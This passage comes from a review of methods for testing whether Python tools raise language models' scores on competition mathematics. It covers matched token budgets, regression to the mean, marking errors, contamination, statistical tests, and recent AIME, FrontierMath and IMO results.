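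*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) matched the budgets more exactly, by counting the tokens written. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each wrote 16 chains of thought for each of 150 GSM8K and 150 MATH-500 questions. To estimate the accuracy of voting with four chains, for example, Mirzaei drew four of the 16 at random, took the vote, and repeated this 200 times. Mirzaei did the same for other numbers of chains and plotted accuracy against tokens. A method is worth using only if it is more accurate than voting with the same number of tokens.

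For the smallest model on GSM8K, the accuracy curve rises from 70.1% with one chain (297 tokens) to 80.9% with 16 chains (4,749 tokens). The table compares three methods with this curve. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and rewrites its own answer three times.

| Method | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Voting at the same cost | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought, greedy | 292 | 72.0% | 70.1% | +1.9 |
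| Self-Refine | 1,784 | 72.0% | 78.3% | −6.3 |
| Multi-agent debate | 2,539 | 74.0% | 79.2% | −5.2 |

Debate looks two points better than a single chain of thought, but it is 5.2 points worse than voting with the same number of tokens. Of 36 such comparisons across models, methods and tests, none showed a method reliably beating voting, and ten showed one doing reliably worse. The models were small, and none of the methods used a tool. An interpreter gives the model information from outside, which self-criticism does not, so a tool system could well beat voting with the same number of tokens.

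Mirzaei also tested the effect of counting the tokens a model reads. In one method, the model writes eight answers, reads them all and picks the best. With this method, the smallest model scored 7.7 points below the curve on GSM8K when only written tokens were counted, and 9.1 points below when all tokens were. A similar correction should apply to tool systems that reread a long conversation.

Matching budgets can also favour the tool. As the ReTool model learned to use Python, its replies became so much shorter that five of them were about as long in total as three of the original length.

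Voting is not always the best use of a no-tool budget. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) compares strategies on AIME 2024 with up to 24,000 reasoning tokens, and voting hardly helped the two weaker of its three models. This may be because of how the software extracted the answers, or because several short attempts are worth less than one long one on hard problems. The no-tool side should therefore be free to use its tokens on longer reasoning or on more replies.

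Token counts don't measure how long a method takes. In *When Do Tools and Planning Help Large Language Models Think?*, Ghoshal and Al-Bustami (2026) gave GPT-4o tools for questions about events. Its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 67.5%, but the average time per question rose from about 8 seconds to 317 seconds. Running Python on a mathematics problem usually takes much less time, though a program that searches millions of cases can also take minutes.

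### Questions sorted by difficulty

A tool may help on hard questions and get in the way on easy ones, and an average over all questions would hide this. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, tested 16 models for this pattern. Each model first answered every GSM8K question eight times without a tool. A question counted as simple for that model if at least four of the eight answers were right, and complex otherwise. The model then answered each question eight more times with the option of using Python.

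The table shows five of the models. The last column combines the two groups, weighted by the number of questions in each.

| Model | Simple questions | No tool → tool | Complex questions | No tool → tool | All questions, no tool → tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,260 | 99.28% → 95.01% | 59 | 11.22% → 17.03% | 95.3% → 91.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 1,123 | 97.97% → 86.48% | 196 | 11.91% → 62.86% | 85.2% → 83.0% |
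| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 360 | 70.98% → 72.84% | 959 | 23.38% → 68.54% | 36.4% → 69.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,274 | 99.22% → 97.60% | 45 | 8.06% → 10.28% | 96.1% → 94.6% |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 1,173 | 89.86% → 96.93% | 146 | 19.26% → 52.74% | 82.0% → 92.0% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that tools are crucial for complex problems and that models should avoid them on simple ones. They suggest that unnecessary tool calls add text to the conversation that disrupts the model's reasoning. But Gemini 3's 51-point gain on complex questions applies to only 196 questions, and its overall score fell by 2.2 points.

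Part of the pattern comes from the sorting. A group chosen for its extreme scores tends to score closer to the average the next time, because the extreme scores were partly luck. This is called regression to the mean. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving every question, with or without the tool. Eight attempts can turn out in 2⁸ = 256 equally likely ways. In 163 of these, at least four attempts are right, and the average is 4.86 out of 8, or 60.7%. In the other 93, the average is 2.49 out of 8, or 31.2%. When the model tries again with the tool, both groups score 50%. The tool seems to lower accuracy by 10.7 points on simple questions and raise it by 18.8 points on complex ones, although it has no effect.

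Regression to the mean cannot explain the largest changes. Gemini 3's complex group would regress the most if it contained only questions that the model never solves and questions that it nearly always solves but happened to get right only three times out of eight. To produce the group's average of 11.91%, the second kind would have to make up 11.91 / 37.5, or about 32%, of the group. A rerun without a tool would then score about 32%, half of the 62.86% with the tool. By the same reasoning, the simple group would score at least 95.9% on a rerun, well above the 86.48% with the tool. For Qwen3-8B, however, regression alone could produce the 2.2-point gain on complex questions.

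Ruling out regression does not prove that the tool caused the rest of the gain. Gemini 3 scored only 85.2% overall without a tool, while the much older Llama 3.1 70B scored 96.1% on GSM8K with chain of thought in the tests by Sprague and colleagues. Claude Haiku 4.5's 36.4% is even less believable for school problems. Lost replies or answers that the software could not read may have put questions in the complex group, and a tool run without these faults would then show a large gain there. Zeng and colleagues report failed connections, and Gemini 3's two groups on the AIME contain only 50 of the 60 questions.

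Sorting questions on one set of runs and measuring on another avoids regression to the mean. A model could answer each question 16 times without a tool, with the first eight answers deciding the question's group and the last eight giving the baseline. In the 50% example, the baseline would then be 50% in both groups and the tool's apparent effect would vanish. Ariel and colleagues took the same precaution when they studied how gains from chain of thought depend on a model's baseline accuracy, using different prompt templates to measure the gain and the accuracy so that a lucky run could not affect both.

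Another solution is to sample enough answers to make chance error negligible. In a second experiment on GSM8K and AIME questions, Zeng and colleagues sorted questions by their success rate over 1,024 answers each. For a question with a 50% success rate, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 17.7 points with eight answers and 1.6 with 1,024. Python still helped Qwen3-8B most on questions that it solved 20% to 40% of the time without a tool, and hurt it on those that it solved more than about 80% of the time.

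The models called tools about as often on simple questions as on hard ones. On GSM8K, Gemini 3 made 0.86 calls per simple question and 0.88 per complex one. Zeng and colleagues changed the training reward of a 7-billion-parameter model to subtract 0.05 for every call in a correct solution. Across GSM8K and the two AIME sets, its average number of calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7, while its average accuracy fell by only about one point. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) proposes judging every call by whether the model needs it, whether it improves the answer and whether the improvement justifies the resources used.

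### Marking answers in words and numbers

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of marking programs, reports that changing only the method for finding the answer in a reply can change a MATH score by up to 10 points. One rule-based program produced 10.4% false negatives (correct answers marked wrong) on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong answers. *TinyV* (2025) traces most false negatives to differences in language, formatting and notation.

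These errors matter most when the two sides write their answers differently, as often happens with tool systems. If the key is √3/3 and Python prints 0.57735, a program that compares expressions will reject the answer, while one that compares values with some tolerance will accept it. A chain of thought is more likely to give the exact form, but its answer is harder for a program to extract. If a reply ends with "so 12 eggs are left, enough for 3 cakes", a program that takes the last number will grade 3 instead of 12. Replies that the scoring program couldn't parse may also explain part of the interpreter's lead on GSM-Hard in the tests by Sprague and colleagues.

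Loose scoring can favour chain-of-thought prompting over tool use. *Checking the Checkers* describes a scoring program that accepts an answer one away from the key whenever the key is 10,000 or more. On GSM-Hard, which uses large numbers, such a rule would accept a long multiplication whose last digit is off by one. Python does not make that mistake, so the rule would reduce the measured gain from using it.

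Averaging over more runs does not remove these marking errors, because a program that rejects a certain form of answer will reject it every time. The review cites a correlation of 0.53 between marking errors on eight replies to the same question, although the question's difficulty may explain part of this.

The software used to run a test can also affect the score. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran the same models on AIME 2024 with two software packages, lighteval and evalchemy, averaging over three runs. The model S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with lighteval and 17.7% with evalchemy, while another model scored 26.6% with both. Such packages differ in their prompt templates, inference software and methods of extracting answers. A baseline copied from a paper that used a different package may therefore be off by several points.

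Testing the marking program before the experiment can catch errors. Mirzaei wrote the correct answer to every GSM8K and MATH-500 question into artificial replies with six small variations, such as extra spaces or a full stop after the answer, and the program accepted them all. Mirzaei's conclusion that any failures in the real experiment must be the models' own is too strong, because real replies vary in many more than six ways. A tool study would also need artificial replies in the forms that Python prints.

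*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a platform that marks each answer in two ways. A rule-based program converts the answer into a mathematical expression and compares it with the key, and a language model separately judges whether the two are equivalent. If the two results disagree, a person checks the reply. The software also flags very short replies, which may have hit a token limit, and replies that contain the correct answer somewhere in their reasoning. Ariel and colleagues had people check the answers that their lenient scoring accepted but their strict scoring rejected, and 98.1% were correct.

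### Questions that models have seen before

GSM8K and MATH have been public since 2021, and AIME problems appear on many websites soon after the exam. If questions and answers end up in a model's training data (contamination), the model may reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. When both sides of a comparison use the same model, contamination usually shrinks the measured gain from a tool. Suppose a tool adds 10 points on new questions, and the model has memorized the answers to a fifth of the test. The tool can help only on the other four-fifths, so the measured gain is 8 points. If the two sides use different models, contamination can just as easily create a gain.

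The way to measure the problem is to write new questions of the same difficulty. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K. In one problem, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and needs to know what price to sell them at to make $24 (the answer is $44). To check that the difficulty matched, they gave people 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could. People solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier. Other people tried to pick the one new problem out of five and were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

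The most affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems, and several families, including Phi and Mistral, did worse on them at almost every model size. The strongest models scored about the same on both sets. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems tended to show larger drops, which suggests that these models had seen the problems in training. Contaminated models could still reason, since Phi-2 dropped 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

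The AIME has new questions every year. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams, using human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than their 2025 results predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. A search also found that eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems were already online in a similar form, though most of the eight were easy.

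A model's score can drop on a new exam for reasons other than memorization of older problems. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that a model scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% on AIME 2025, which came out after its training data ended. The model finished its reasoning on only 11 of the 30 new problems, but it got all 11 right. The paper therefore attributes most of the gap to unfinished reasoning on harder problems. Memorization could still contribute, since a model may be more likely to finish a problem it has seen before.

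Developers can overfit to a known test even when no answers leak, because they keep the methods that score well on it. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several models trained with reinforcement learning. One of them, LIMR, scored 30.7% on AIME 2024, up from 20.7% for the Qwen2.5 mathematics model it was trained from, but on AIME 2025 it scored 7.8%, compared with 8.7% for the original. The same could happen to a tool system whose developers repeatedly checked it against AIME 2024.

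The 2026 exams are a safer choice for testing models from 2025. *Seirênes* (2026) uses AIME 2026 and the February 2026 Harvard-MIT tournament because both took place months after the release of the Qwen3 models it tests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that makers of tests such as GSM8K keep some questions private and add a canary string, a unique piece of text that makes the test easy to detect in training data.

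### Error bars on a 30-question exam

Suppose a system has an accuracy of p on a certain kind of question and takes a test of Q such questions. The standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/Q).

For an accuracy of 90% on 30 AIME questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/30) = 0.055, or 5.5 points. A rough 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a score of 90% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 79% to nearly 100%.

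Part of this error comes from chance in the model's replies and part from the choice of questions. If p_i is the chance that the system solves question i, and each question gets k replies, the variance of the average score is

Var(p_i)/Q + mean of p_i(1 − p_i)/(Qk).

More replies shrink the second term but not the first. A model that always solves 90% of AIME questions and never solves the other 10% would get the same score every time it took a given 30-question exam. Another exam could easily contain one or six of the questions it can't solve, so the standard error for AIME questions in general is still 5.5 points. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes the same point and uses problems, not replies, as the units in its statistical tests. Balunovic and colleagues instead count four replies to each question as four independent answers. This halves the standard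 error to 2.7 points, which is right only if all the questions are equally hard for the model.

Random variation in a model's replies is large by itself. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each and report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because the standard deviation of a score on 30 independent answers cannot exceed 9.1 points. The largest standard deviation in their table for AIME 2024 and 2025 is 8.9. Some published gains disappeared when they averaged ten runs. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but on AIME 2024 one of these models scored 31.3% (standard deviation 7.7), compared with 28.7% (standard deviation 4.8) for the model it started from.

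Averaging over more replies reduces chance variation quickly at first. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) found that AIME 2024 scores averaged over eight replies per question had standard deviations of about 2 to 6 points. With 32 replies, *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) measured 0.7 to 1.2 points. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) recommends at least 64 replies for tests this small. Hochlehnert and colleagues suggest at least ten runs, which is enough to show that a 10-point gain came from one lucky run, but not to tell whether a 2-point difference is real.

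In the same study, a model's AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points between computing clusters with different hardware, even with the same settings. Changing the sampling temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. Running both systems on the same machines avoids the hardware problem. Temperature is harder to handle because a tool system and a text-only model may work best at different temperatures, so each needs its own setting, chosen on questions outside the test.

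### Paired tests

When two systems answer the same questions, those that both get right or both get wrong don't show which system is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the questions that exactly one system gets right. If the tool makes no difference, each system is equally likely to be the one that got a given question right.

Suppose a tool system and its no-tool baseline differ on five of 30 AIME questions, and the tool system wins four of them. Its net gain is three questions, or 10 percentage points. If each of the five were equally likely to go either way, 12 of the 32 possible outcomes would be at least this uneven, so p = 0.375. The approximate 95% interval for the gain runs from −4 to +24 points.

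To reach p < 0.05 without losing any questions, the tool system would have to win six, a gain of 20 points (p = 2/64 = 0.031). If it lost one question, it would have to win eight. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) recommends this exact calculation instead of the usual approximation when two systems differ on fewer than ten questions.

Testing two systems on the same questions, called pairing, makes a comparison more sensitive because question difficulty affects both systems. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares 40 pairs of models and finds that ignoring the pairing would typically require about 2.15 times as many questions. Small gains still need large tests, and the AIME has only 30 questions a year. If two systems differ in correctness on 10% of the questions and one's true accuracy is 3 percentage points higher, a test needs about 870 questions for an 80% chance of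 detecting the difference at the 5% level.

When each system answers a question several times, its score on that question is a fraction rather than right or wrong, so McNemar's test no longer applies directly. Mirzaei instead uses a bootstrap, which draws 150 questions at random from the 150 in the test, allowing repeats, and computes the gain on them. Each draw keeps both systems' answers to a question together. The middle 95% of the gains from 10,000 draws form the interval.

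Testing many methods produces false discoveries. With 20 useless methods and a threshold of 0.05, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, if the tests are independent. The Holm correction that Mirzaei applies multiplies the smallest of m p-values by m, the next by m − 1, and so on. In one MATH-500 comparison, greedy chain of thought scored 5.7 points above a single sampled chain, with an interval of 0.4 to 11.1. The interval excludes zero, but after correction for seven methods the p-value was 0.204. A tool study that tries several prompts, models and tests and reports the best result needs the same correction.

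### A protocol for a fair test

1. Use the same weights on both sides. If the tool system had extra training, train a copy for the same amount on the same problems in text alone.
2. Write several prompts for each side and allow the same number of tuning attempts, using questions that are not in the test. Let the no-tool side reason freely.
3. Choose questions newer than the model, and enough of them to detect the gain that matters.
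4. Count the tokens read and written, the calls and the time. Plot accuracy against cost for both sides, with voting and with longer replies.
5. Mark both sides with the same program, after testing it on each side's style of answer. Have someone check the rejected answers without knowing which side wrote them.
6. On a small test, run each side at least ten times on the same machines. If the results are to appear by difficulty, sort the questions using separate runs.
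7. Report the gain over all questions with an interval that treats questions as the unit, the number of questions that only one side solved, and the number of comparisons made.
8. Publish the prompts, the replies and the marking program.

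## Competition mathematics with and without code

In 2023, access to a code interpreter raised models' scores on competition problems by tens of points. On MATH, GPT-4 gained 19 or 27 points, depending on which of its two published text-only scores is the baseline, and ToRA scored about 30 points higher than text-only models of the same size. The gains could be this large because, without a tool, GPT-4 missed about half of the problems and Llama 2 missed nearly all of them. Reasoning models now solve most competition problems without code, so Python can improve their scores much less.

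### Pairs from the developers

In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini scored 98.4% and 99.5% on AIME 2025 with a Python interpreter. Both models got all 30 questions right when the final answer to each was chosen by a vote among eight answers. OpenAI added that access to a computer makes the exam meaningfully easier, and that these scores "should not be compared to the performance of models without tool access".

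The warning makes sense for ranking different models, but measuring what Python adds to o4-mini requires comparing its scores with and without Python. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (August 2025) lists text-only scores of 88.9% for o3 and 92.7% for o4-mini, so Python added 9.5 and 6.8 points, respectively. Both sets of scores are at high reasoning effort, but they come from separate announcements, and the prompts or token limits may have differed.

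The August table does not report scores both with and without tools for the same benchmark. It gives scores on the AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) only without tools, and on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems from the research group Epoch AI, only with Python.

The next table lists some same-model pairs from 2023 to 2026.

| Model | Date | Test | Without code | With code | Gain (points) | Settings |
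|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | MATH | 42.5% or 50.4% | 69.7% | 27.2 or 19.3 | Code interpreter |
| o3 | 2025 | AIME 2025 | 88.9% | 98.4% | 9.5 | High effort, two announcements |
| o4-mini | 2025 | AIME 2025 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 6.8 | High effort, two announcements |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | May 2026 | AIME 2025 | 73.1% | 69.6% | −3.5 | Python offered without extra training, 16 replies |
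| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | May 2026 | AIME 2026 | 76.7% | 72.3% | −4.4 | Python offered without extra training, 16 replies |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | ArXivMath | 90.8% | 91.3% | 0.5 | Maximum effort, 4 replies |

The Qwen3 scores come from Hwang and colleagues, who gave the model Python without further training as a control for their own system. Over five competition sets, it averaged 65.0% when reasoning in text alone and 62.6% with Python. The difference is well within the margin of error of each average, which is close to six points.

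Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5 on ArXivMath, a set of final-answer questions that MathArena takes from new research papers. The June 2026 release has 49 questions, and the model answered each one four times, so each score is out of 196 answers. It got 178 right (90.8%) without tools and 179 (91.3%) with them. Anthropic does not name the tools used in this test. They may include more than a code interpreter, because the "with tools" setting on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions, also includes web search.

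Reports on the newest models often don't give scores both with and without code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists no AIME or HMMT score, and its only mathematics test is the hardest tier of FrontierMath, for which it gives one score per model.

### Pairs assembled from different laboratories

When no paper reports a model's scores both with and without code, estimating the effect of code by comparing scores from different papers can mislead. For gpt-oss-20b, its smaller open model, OpenAI reports 98.7% on AIME 2025 with tools, while Cheng and colleagues measured 86.7% with a Python sandbox. Hwang and colleagues measured 69.8% without tools, at medium reasoning effort. Subtracting this last score from the other two gives differences of 28.9 and 16.9 points, neither of which is the effect of Python.

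Token limits cause some of these differences. Hwang and colleagues stopped every reply at 32,000 tokens, while Cheng and colleagues allowed about 80,000. Without a tool, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 50.2% on HMMT 2025 under the shorter limit and 68.8% under the longer one. On AIME 2025, it scored 73.1% and 82.5%, respectively.

The token limit can even decide which system scores higher. Hwang and colleagues report that THINC-4B, their small model that reasons in code, beats Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a text-only model about 60 times its size, by 74.0% to 68.8% on HMMT and 56.1% to 54.1% on BeyondAIME. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, the same large model scored 88.8% on HMMT and 71.8% on BeyondAIME. THINC-4B would trail those scores by 14.8 and 15.7 points. A short limit probably hurts text-only reasoning most, because the model spends tokens on calculations that a program could do in one line. THINC-4B's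 replies average only 13,500 tokens, so the limit rarely affects it.

A user who needs short replies may still prefer THINC-4B, which beats the large model at 32,000 tokens but may not at 80,000.

### What code adds to different problems

Cheng and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash label the main purpose of the code in each problem solved by TRICE-30B, their tool-trained model. The four labels were empirical discovery (computing small cases to find a pattern), algorithmic search, computation offloading and conjecture verification. The model used code more often to explore than to do plain arithmetic. The labels cover only solved problems, so they leave out cases where using code led to a wrong answer.

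The simplest use of code is exact arithmetic. If a problem asks for the last three digits of 2²⁰²⁶, `pow(2, 2026, 1000)` in Python returns 864. A person or a text-only model can notice that the last three digits of the powers of 2 repeat every 100 steps from 2³ onwards, so 2²⁰²⁶ ends in the same digits as 2²⁶ = 67,108,864. A strong reasoning model can find this shortcut easily, so Python saves it only a little time. A weaker model may not know the shortcut, or may make a mistake in the multiplication.

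Enumeration helps more because there can be far too many cases for a written solution. It works when the problem is finite and the conditions are easy to state in code. Many AIME questions fit this description, since their answers are whole numbers below 1,000.

Computing small cases is useful when the general answer is unknown. Suppose every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, with no three lines crossing at the same place inside. One, two, three, four and five points divide the disc into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, which suggests that each new point doubles the count. But six points give 31 regions, and ten give 256, where doubling would predict 512. A program that counts a few more cases therefore shows that the guess is wrong. The right formula still needs a proof, but a model given the true counts will not spend time trying to prove the wrong one.

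Other problems require finding an idea. Among any 51 different integers from 1 to 100, one always divides another. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 51 numbers, so a program cannot try them all, but the proof is short. Every number is an odd number times a power of 2. There are only 50 odd numbers up to 100, so two of the 51 chosen numbers share the same odd part, and the smaller divides the larger. A more sophisticated program could settle the case of 100 with a graph algorithm, but the argument works for any n + 1 different numbers chosen from 1 to 2n.

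The table compares the trained TRICE-30B with and without Python, which gives some idea of how these types of problem affect the gain. "Errors removed" is the gain divided by the share of questions the model missed without Python, or (T − N)/(100 − N), where N and T are the scores without and with the tool. The last column gives the same figure for the smaller TRICE-4B.

| Test | Without Python | With Python | Gain (points) | Errors removed | Errors removed, 4B |
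|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.2% | 99.2% | 10.0 | 93% | 84% |
| HMMT 2025 | 81.7% | 92.5% | 10.8 | 59% | 54% |
| BeyondAIME | 71.0% | 82.5% | 11.5 | 40% | 31% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 72.3% | 80.3% | 8.0 | 29% | 20% |
| Apex 2025 | 0.0% | 16.7% | 16.7 | 17% | 9% |

Python raised scores by about the same number of points on the first four tests, but the share of errors it removed differed across tests. Python fixed nearly everything TRICE-30B got wrong on the AIME, but only a sixth of what the model got wrong on Apex 2025, a set of national and international Olympiad problems.

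Harder tests may simply need longer searches, so the falling share alone is not evidence that ideas matter more there. BeyondAIME and IMO-AnswerBench make a better comparison because TRICE-30B scored about the same on both without code, at 71.0% and 72.3%. Python removed 40% of the errors on BeyondAIME and 29% on IMO-AnswerBench, which has Olympiad-style questions with short answers. The smaller model shows the same difference. This fits the view that Olympiad-style questions depend less on computation, though the two sets may differ in other ways.

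The 16.7% score on Apex warrants caution because it probably represents only six correct answers out of 36. All the Apex scores that Cheng and colleagues report are multiples of 1/36.

### The ceiling

The most a tool can add has shrunk as text-only scores have risen. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length, scored 46.4% on AIME 2025 without tools, so Python could add at most 53.6 points. The limit was 7.3 points for o4-mini, which scored 92.7%, and 5.4 points for GPT-5, which scored 94.6%. Tool studies on successively better models would therefore report shrinking gains on this exam even if Python were as useful as before.

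Scores this close to the maximum also make a gain hard to detect. GPT-5 misses fewer than two of the 30 questions in an average attempt, so a tool system cannot correctly answer the six missed questions that a paired test on one run requires to detect a gain.

Dividing the gain from tools by the number of errors made without them, as in the table for TRICE-30B, partly corrects for the ceiling effect, but the measure is unstable when there are few errors. For Claude Opus 5 on ArXivMath, Python or other tools eliminated one of 18 wrong answers, or 6%, and one more lucky answer would have doubled the reduction.

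Two systems that both score near 100% can still differ in how many tokens they use. Cheng and colleagues found that their models' replies were consistently shorter with Python, because a few lines of code replaced long manual calculations. A developer whose model scores near 100% on the AIME could report tokens per solved problem with and without code.

### The tests that replaced MATH-500 and the AIME

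Artificial Analysis's main index contains no competition mathematics. The current version, 5.0, combines nine tests, and models may use tools on six of them. Among the more mathematical tests, models may use tools on the hard subset of CritPt v2, which consists of scientific questions whose answers are Python functions, formulas or numbers. They may not use tools on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

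For mathematics itself, developers have moved to research-level questions with checkable answers:

| Test | Size | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Four tiers of difficulty | Python only, in OpenAI's August 2025 scores |
| ArXivMath | 49 questions in June 2026 | Both ways for Claude Opus 5; allowed for every model on MathArena since August 2026 |
| RiemannBench | 25 private problems | Both ways for Claude models |

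Surge AI, a data company, developed RiemannBench. Mathematics professors, graduate students and Olympiad medallists with doctorates wrote its problems. Each problem has a single closed-form answer that a program can verify. Anthropic averages four attempts at each problem, but each problem is still worth four points.

Models can quickly approach the maximum score on these tests too. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 26.3% on FrontierMath with Python, and o4-mini scored 15.4%. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on tier 4, the hardest, in early 2026. Claude Fable 5 then scored 88% on a revised version of that tier. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, and OpenAI describes the tier as saturated. Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 83.0%, so the test still separates some models, but the best one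 has almost no room to improve.

When a leaderboard lets every model run code by default, it no longer contains text-only scores, so a researcher who wants to measure the gain from code has to run the models without it. MathArena's ArXivMath scores from June 2026, such as 86.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, were text-only. Later scores are not, so an increase from the June scores to later ones could come from a better model or from access to code.

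### Answers found by brute force

THINC-4B used programs to count the integers n up to 100 that equal a + b + ab for different positive integers a and b. A short loop over all pairs finds all 70. This AIME problem can also be solved by argument. Since n + 1 = (a + 1)(b + 1), n can be written this way exactly when n + 1 is a product of two different integers greater than 1. This fails only when n + 1 is prime or the square of a prime. As n runs from 1 to 100, n + 1 runs from 2 to 101, which includes 26 primes and the four squares 4, 9, 25 and 49. So 30 integers fail and 70 work. The marking program gives both solutions the same point.

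People disagree about whether solving problems with a code interpreter counts as mathematical reasoning. Cheng and colleagues describe the interpreter as "not merely a calculator, but a cognitive tool". On this view, the reasoning lies in deciding what to compute and interpreting the output. A model has to turn the question into exact conditions, see that the search is finite, and notice if the result looks wrong. Mathematicians also compute cases before they know what to prove, and they have accepted proofs that rely on a computer to check many cases, such as the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem.

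The opposing view is that code can skip the reasoning the AIME is meant to reward. The exam forbids calculators because its questions are designed to test whether a solver can find a structure such as (a + 1)(b + 1). A loop returns 70 without showing why the other 30 integers fail, and extending it to all integers up to a trillion would be slow. OpenAI partly concedes the point by remarking that a computer makes the AIME easier.

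A third position treats the language model and the interpreter as one system. According to The Decoder, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in 2025 that leading models increasingly relied on symbolic tools like code interpreters to get past the limits of pure language models. He took this as support for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and programs. If he is right, a high score with Python is evidence of what the combination can do, but little evidence of what the language model can do alone.

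Much of the disagreement disappears once the purpose of the score is clear. Someone who needs correct answers can accept the loop's score of 70 in full, but testing whether the model can find and explain a mathematical structure requires its text-only score or, better, a grade for its written argument. Such grades could also show whether access to code makes a model's explanations worse, which final-answer scores cannot show.

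### Proofs at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) grades contestants on their arguments. They have two days to solve six problems, each worth seven points. A program's output cannot serve as a solution to a problem that asks for a proof about every integer, though a model could use code to explore small cases first.

The strongest early result depended heavily on software. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), but experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check a proof. The computation took two to three days. In 2025, an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think worked in natural language from start to finish and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal (Google DeepMind,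 2025). An experimental OpenAI system also scored 35. According to Scientific American, it worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or the internet, and three former IMO medallists graded its proofs. The software developer Simon Willison notes that neither company's 2025 system used tools.

In July 2026 several systems scored the full 42 points. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so, and a gold medal required 29.

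| System | Score | Could it run code? | Who graded the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42 | No | Three AI models, then human experts for one proof per problem |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in Cline's test | 42 | No, it could only submit its solution | AI models |
| RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | Unknown | The IMO's official process |
| Huawei's Celia | 42 | Unknown | The IMO's official process |
| Four systems tested by Deedy Das | 42 each | Unknown | Unknown |

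Claude Opus 5 has the best-documented result. Anthropic gave it no tools, asked for a rigorous proof, and had it write four independent solutions to each problem. Three models from Google and Anthropic judged every solution against a rubric, and a solution counted only if all three accepted it. The models accepted all 24. Human experts then graded the first solution to each problem and gave each seven points. One solution had reached its 256,000-token limit, and Anthropic replaced it with a run at lower effort.

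In *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), Cline, which makes a coding assistant, tested eight models whose only tool was for submitting a solution. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 and Claude Fable 5 scored 41. These scores are generous because Cline ran each model several times and kept its best result on each problem.

RedNote, a Chinese social media company, and Huawei entered the Olympiad itself. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports RedNote's result, and The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* covers both companies. The organisers gave companies the problems only after the students had sat the exam. They set a time limit and allowed no human help. Neither article mentions whether the systems could run code.

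The Standard also describes a test in which Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, the startup Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All four scored 42. Moonshot's model, Kimi K3, scored 35 in Cline's test, so the seven-point difference must have come from the set-up or the graders.

At least two systems therefore reached a perfect score without running any code. None of these tests ran the same model with and without code, though, and Python could not have raised the scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Weaker models would be more informative. In Cline's test, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 and Qwen3.6-35B scored 16, the same as the median student. On problem 3, they scored three and one out of seven, respectively. Testing models at this level with and without Python, using human graders, could show whether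 trying small cases in code helps them find proofs.
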